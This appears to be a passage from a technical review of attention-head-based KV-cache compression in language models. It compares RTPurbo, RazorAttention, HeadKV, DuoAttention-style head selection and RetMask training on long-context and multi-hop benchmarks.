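Giving 30% of heads the full cache instead of 15% changed none of the reported scores by more than 0.3 points. Cutting the share to 10% lowered the score on university-level mathematics questions from 88.2 to 79.3, but the score on a needle test with several similar keys fell only from 98.8 to 97.4. 10% would have seemed nearly enough on the needle test alone. The mathematics score may have fallen more because written answers can run to about 10,000 tokens, and by then the question has left the 8,192-token window.

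For a single attention layer, RTPurbo processed prompts 2.8 times as fast as a standard optimized implementation at 32,000 tokens and 9.4 times as fast at a million. Generation was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast. If 15% of heads still read the whole prompt, the reduction in work can't explain a speedup of more than $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$. The rest of the 9.4-fold speedup must come from faster code or from timing a layer with fewer retrieval heads. The speedup for the whole model would be smaller, because attention is only part of the computation.

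The memory saving is also less certain than the speed. Zhou and colleagues report a "memory sparsity" of 85 to 88% at 64,000 tokens, but this counts the tokens the heads read at one step. The retrieval heads must store the whole text because the next step may need different tokens. In this model, eight query heads share each cache, so if the 210 retrieval heads were scattered at random, about 69% of the caches would have to stay full.

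### Questions that need several facts

With RazorAttention, the average LongBench score fell by less than one point, but the HotpotQA score fell by nearly four points and the MuSiQue score by nine, about a quarter of its original value. Both datasets contain multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

Part of the reason may be that a small loss on single needles can compound into a large one on multi-hop questions. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) points out that if each needed fact independently survives compression with probability $p$, a task that needs two facts succeeds with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.9$, that is 0.81, and with four facts it is 0.66.

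The second fact may also be harder to find. If a question asks where a film's director was born without naming the director, the model must find the name before it can search for the birthplace, so nothing in the question matches the second passage word for word. RazorAttention chooses heads by how well they match identical tokens, so it may miss heads that help with such searches.

The multi-hop losses don't appear in every test. In Tang and colleagues' own tests, the MuSiQue score rose from 27.9 to 28.8 in Qwen1.5-7B and fell only from 23.0 to 22.0 in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B reads at most 8,192 tokens, so a 4,000-token window covered about half of even the longest text. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, RazorAttention lost only 0.6 points on the RULER version of HotpotQA at 64,000 tokens.

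RTPurbo lost no points on HotpotQA and three on MuSiQue. Retraining may explain much of the improvement over RazorAttention, but the two systems also use different tests to choose heads.

### Graded budgets

A two-way split gives a head either the whole text or a window. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Heads Matter*, instead vary the number of tokens that each head keeps. Their method, HeadKV, starts with an equal budget of $b$ tokens per head, moves a fraction $1/\beta$ of it into a shared pool $B$, and divides the pool by importance:

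$$B = \frac{b}{\beta} \times LH, \qquad b_h = \left(b - \frac{b}{\beta}\right) + S_h B .$$

Here $LH$ is the number of heads in the model, and $S_h$ is head $h$'s share of the total importance. With 1,024 heads, $b = 128$ and $\beta = 2$, every head keeps 64 tokens and the pool holds 65,536. A head with 1% of the importance gets another 655, for 719 in total, while a head with no importance stays at 64. Each head fills its budget with the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt.

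The copying test gives most heads a score of zero, so it can't be used to set graded budgets for them. Fu and colleagues therefore add up each head's attention to the correct answer, using needles that require a step of reasoning. One needle gives the ages and favourite activities of John and Mary, and the question asks for the favourite activity of the younger one.

Llama-3-8B scored 32.9 with the full cache on six sets of document questions, with texts averaging 8,683 tokens. With the cache cut to an average of 128 tokens per head, it scored 26.4 with equal budgets, 30.4 with budgets based on the copying test, and 32.0 with budgets based on the new scores. Most of the gain therefore came from making the budgets unequal. The comparison slightly favours HeadKV, since the reported result is the best from eight values of $\beta$.

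A budget of 128 tokens is 1.5% of the average text, but the memory saving may be smaller than this suggests. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that two related methods copy each shared cache for every query head so that the heads can keep different tokens. If HeadKV does the same in Llama-3-8B, its 1,024 separate budgets add up to about 6% of the original cache. These methods also store the full cache until the model has processed the whole prompt, whereas a window can discard tokens while the model is still processing it.

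HeadKV has another disadvantage in conversations. It chooses which tokens to keep after seeing the first question, so it may discard tokens that a follow-up question needs. Tang and colleagues show this failure with SnapKV, which HeadKV uses to select tokens. Heads that keep the full cache avoid the problem.

### Long written reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and much of what they need to look up is their own earlier text. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, found that DuoAttention, which chooses heads by passkey recall, worked worse on these models than on ordinary ones.

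They trained a gate for each cache with reinforcement learning instead. The model's weights stayed frozen while it solved mathematics problems. Correct answers earned a reward, and a penalty pushed the gates towards the window. They then compressed 60% of the caches in a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on questions about 64,000-token texts. The model scored 45.3 with the new choice of heads, 35.3 with DuoAttention's, and 49.3 with the full cache.

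The errors differed too. Limiting the heads that DuoAttention would protect mostly produced answers that ran past the length limit, while limiting those the new gates would protect led to repetition and wrong answers. A list of heads chosen for recall may therefore leave out heads that keep a long argument coherent.

The share of heads that need the full cache depends on the window given to the rest. Du and colleagues could compress only 20 to 60% of the caches without much loss, compared with RTPurbo's 85% of heads, but their windows held 64 recent tokens instead of 8,192. On a set of mathematics problems where the full cache scored 80.8, compressing 60% of the caches gave 75.0 with 64 recent tokens and 80.4 with 128. With 80% compressed, the score was 40.6 with 64 tokens and 64.6 with 256.

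### How retraining can move the work

RTPurbo's results show that a model very close to the original can work with 15% of its heads attending to the whole text. The other 85% may not have been local before the retraining, which could have shifted long-range retrieval from them to the retrieval heads. RazorAttention is better evidence about the original model because it leaves the weights unchanged.

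Training can greatly reorganise attention with little effect on prediction. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained OLMo-7B with a penalty on every link between two tokens, while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. The retrained model used 0.44% of the possible links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On some tasks, up to four times fewer heads were enough to account for the retrained models' answers. The training texts had at most 512 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how long-range retrieval would change.

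Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, went much further than giving heads a short window. They kept ten of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B, chosen by removing each head in turn and testing the model on a lookup task. They replaced the rest with recurrent heads, which have a fixed-size memory, and trained the new model to imitate the original. On five tasks that rely on retrieval, the new model reached 95% of the original's average score, compared with 49% when no attention heads remained. One of the five is the lookup task used to choose the heads, and without it the figures are 93% and 66%.

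The choice of heads mattered more than their number. Keeping all 96 heads in three evenly spaced layers gave between 82% and 96%, depending on the layers. The recurrent heads learned new functions during training, and five of them were important for the lookup task, so ten is not an estimate of how many heads did retrieval in the original model. Bick and colleagues also warn that multi-hop retrieval may need heads that their lookup task doesn't identify.

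Even without retraining, a windowed head can still get information from distant tokens, though it can't read them directly. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) raises the possibility that the keys and values stored inside a window carry information from tokens that have already left it. In a model with 48 layers and windows of 8,192 tokens, information could in principle travel one window per layer, or about 393,000 tokens in all.

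### Training a model to strengthen its retrieval heads

Researchers can also use lists of retrieval heads to improve a model, though this doesn't save any memory. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, January 2026) introduced RetMask, which trains a model to prefer its normal answers to those it gives with its retrieval heads switched off.

They used the copying test to choose the heads, 40 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. For each request $x$ in a large collection of ordinary chats, the intact model wrote an answer $y^+$ and the model without those heads wrote an answer $y^-$. Training then minimised

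$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right),$$

averaged over the requests. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the original. The loss falls when the intact model's answer becomes more likely relative to the other one. No person or other model has to judge the answers.

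The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, at 128,000 tokens. The controls took the rejected answers from other sources.

| Source of rejected answers | Average | Citing sources | Re-ranking passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 27.8 |
| Retrieval heads off | 48.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 33.5 |
| As many other heads off | 47.2 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 34.6 |
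| A smaller model | 47.5 | 4.2 | 13.4 | 33.1 |

When Ma and Okazaki switched off other heads instead, they still got about a third of the average gain, so that third doesn't depend on retrieval heads. Summaries improved no more with RetMask than in that control. The results for citing sources and re-ranking passages are better evidence for the method, because RetMask improved both far more than the controls did.

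The training texts were short, with requests averaging 64 tokens and answers averaging 495, yet the model improved on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The average copying score of the 40 selected heads rose by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the rest. Training can thus strengthen existing retrieval heads without long texts. Scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same.

Qwen3-8B gained only 0.9 points at 128,000 tokens, and switching off random heads worked slightly better at that length. Ma and Okazaki suggest that retrieval is spread over more heads in Qwen3-8B, so the remaining heads compensate and the rejected answers are not much worse. They report larger gains in models where retrieval is more concentrated. However, they tested only four models, and one model's copying scores are not comparable with those of the others.
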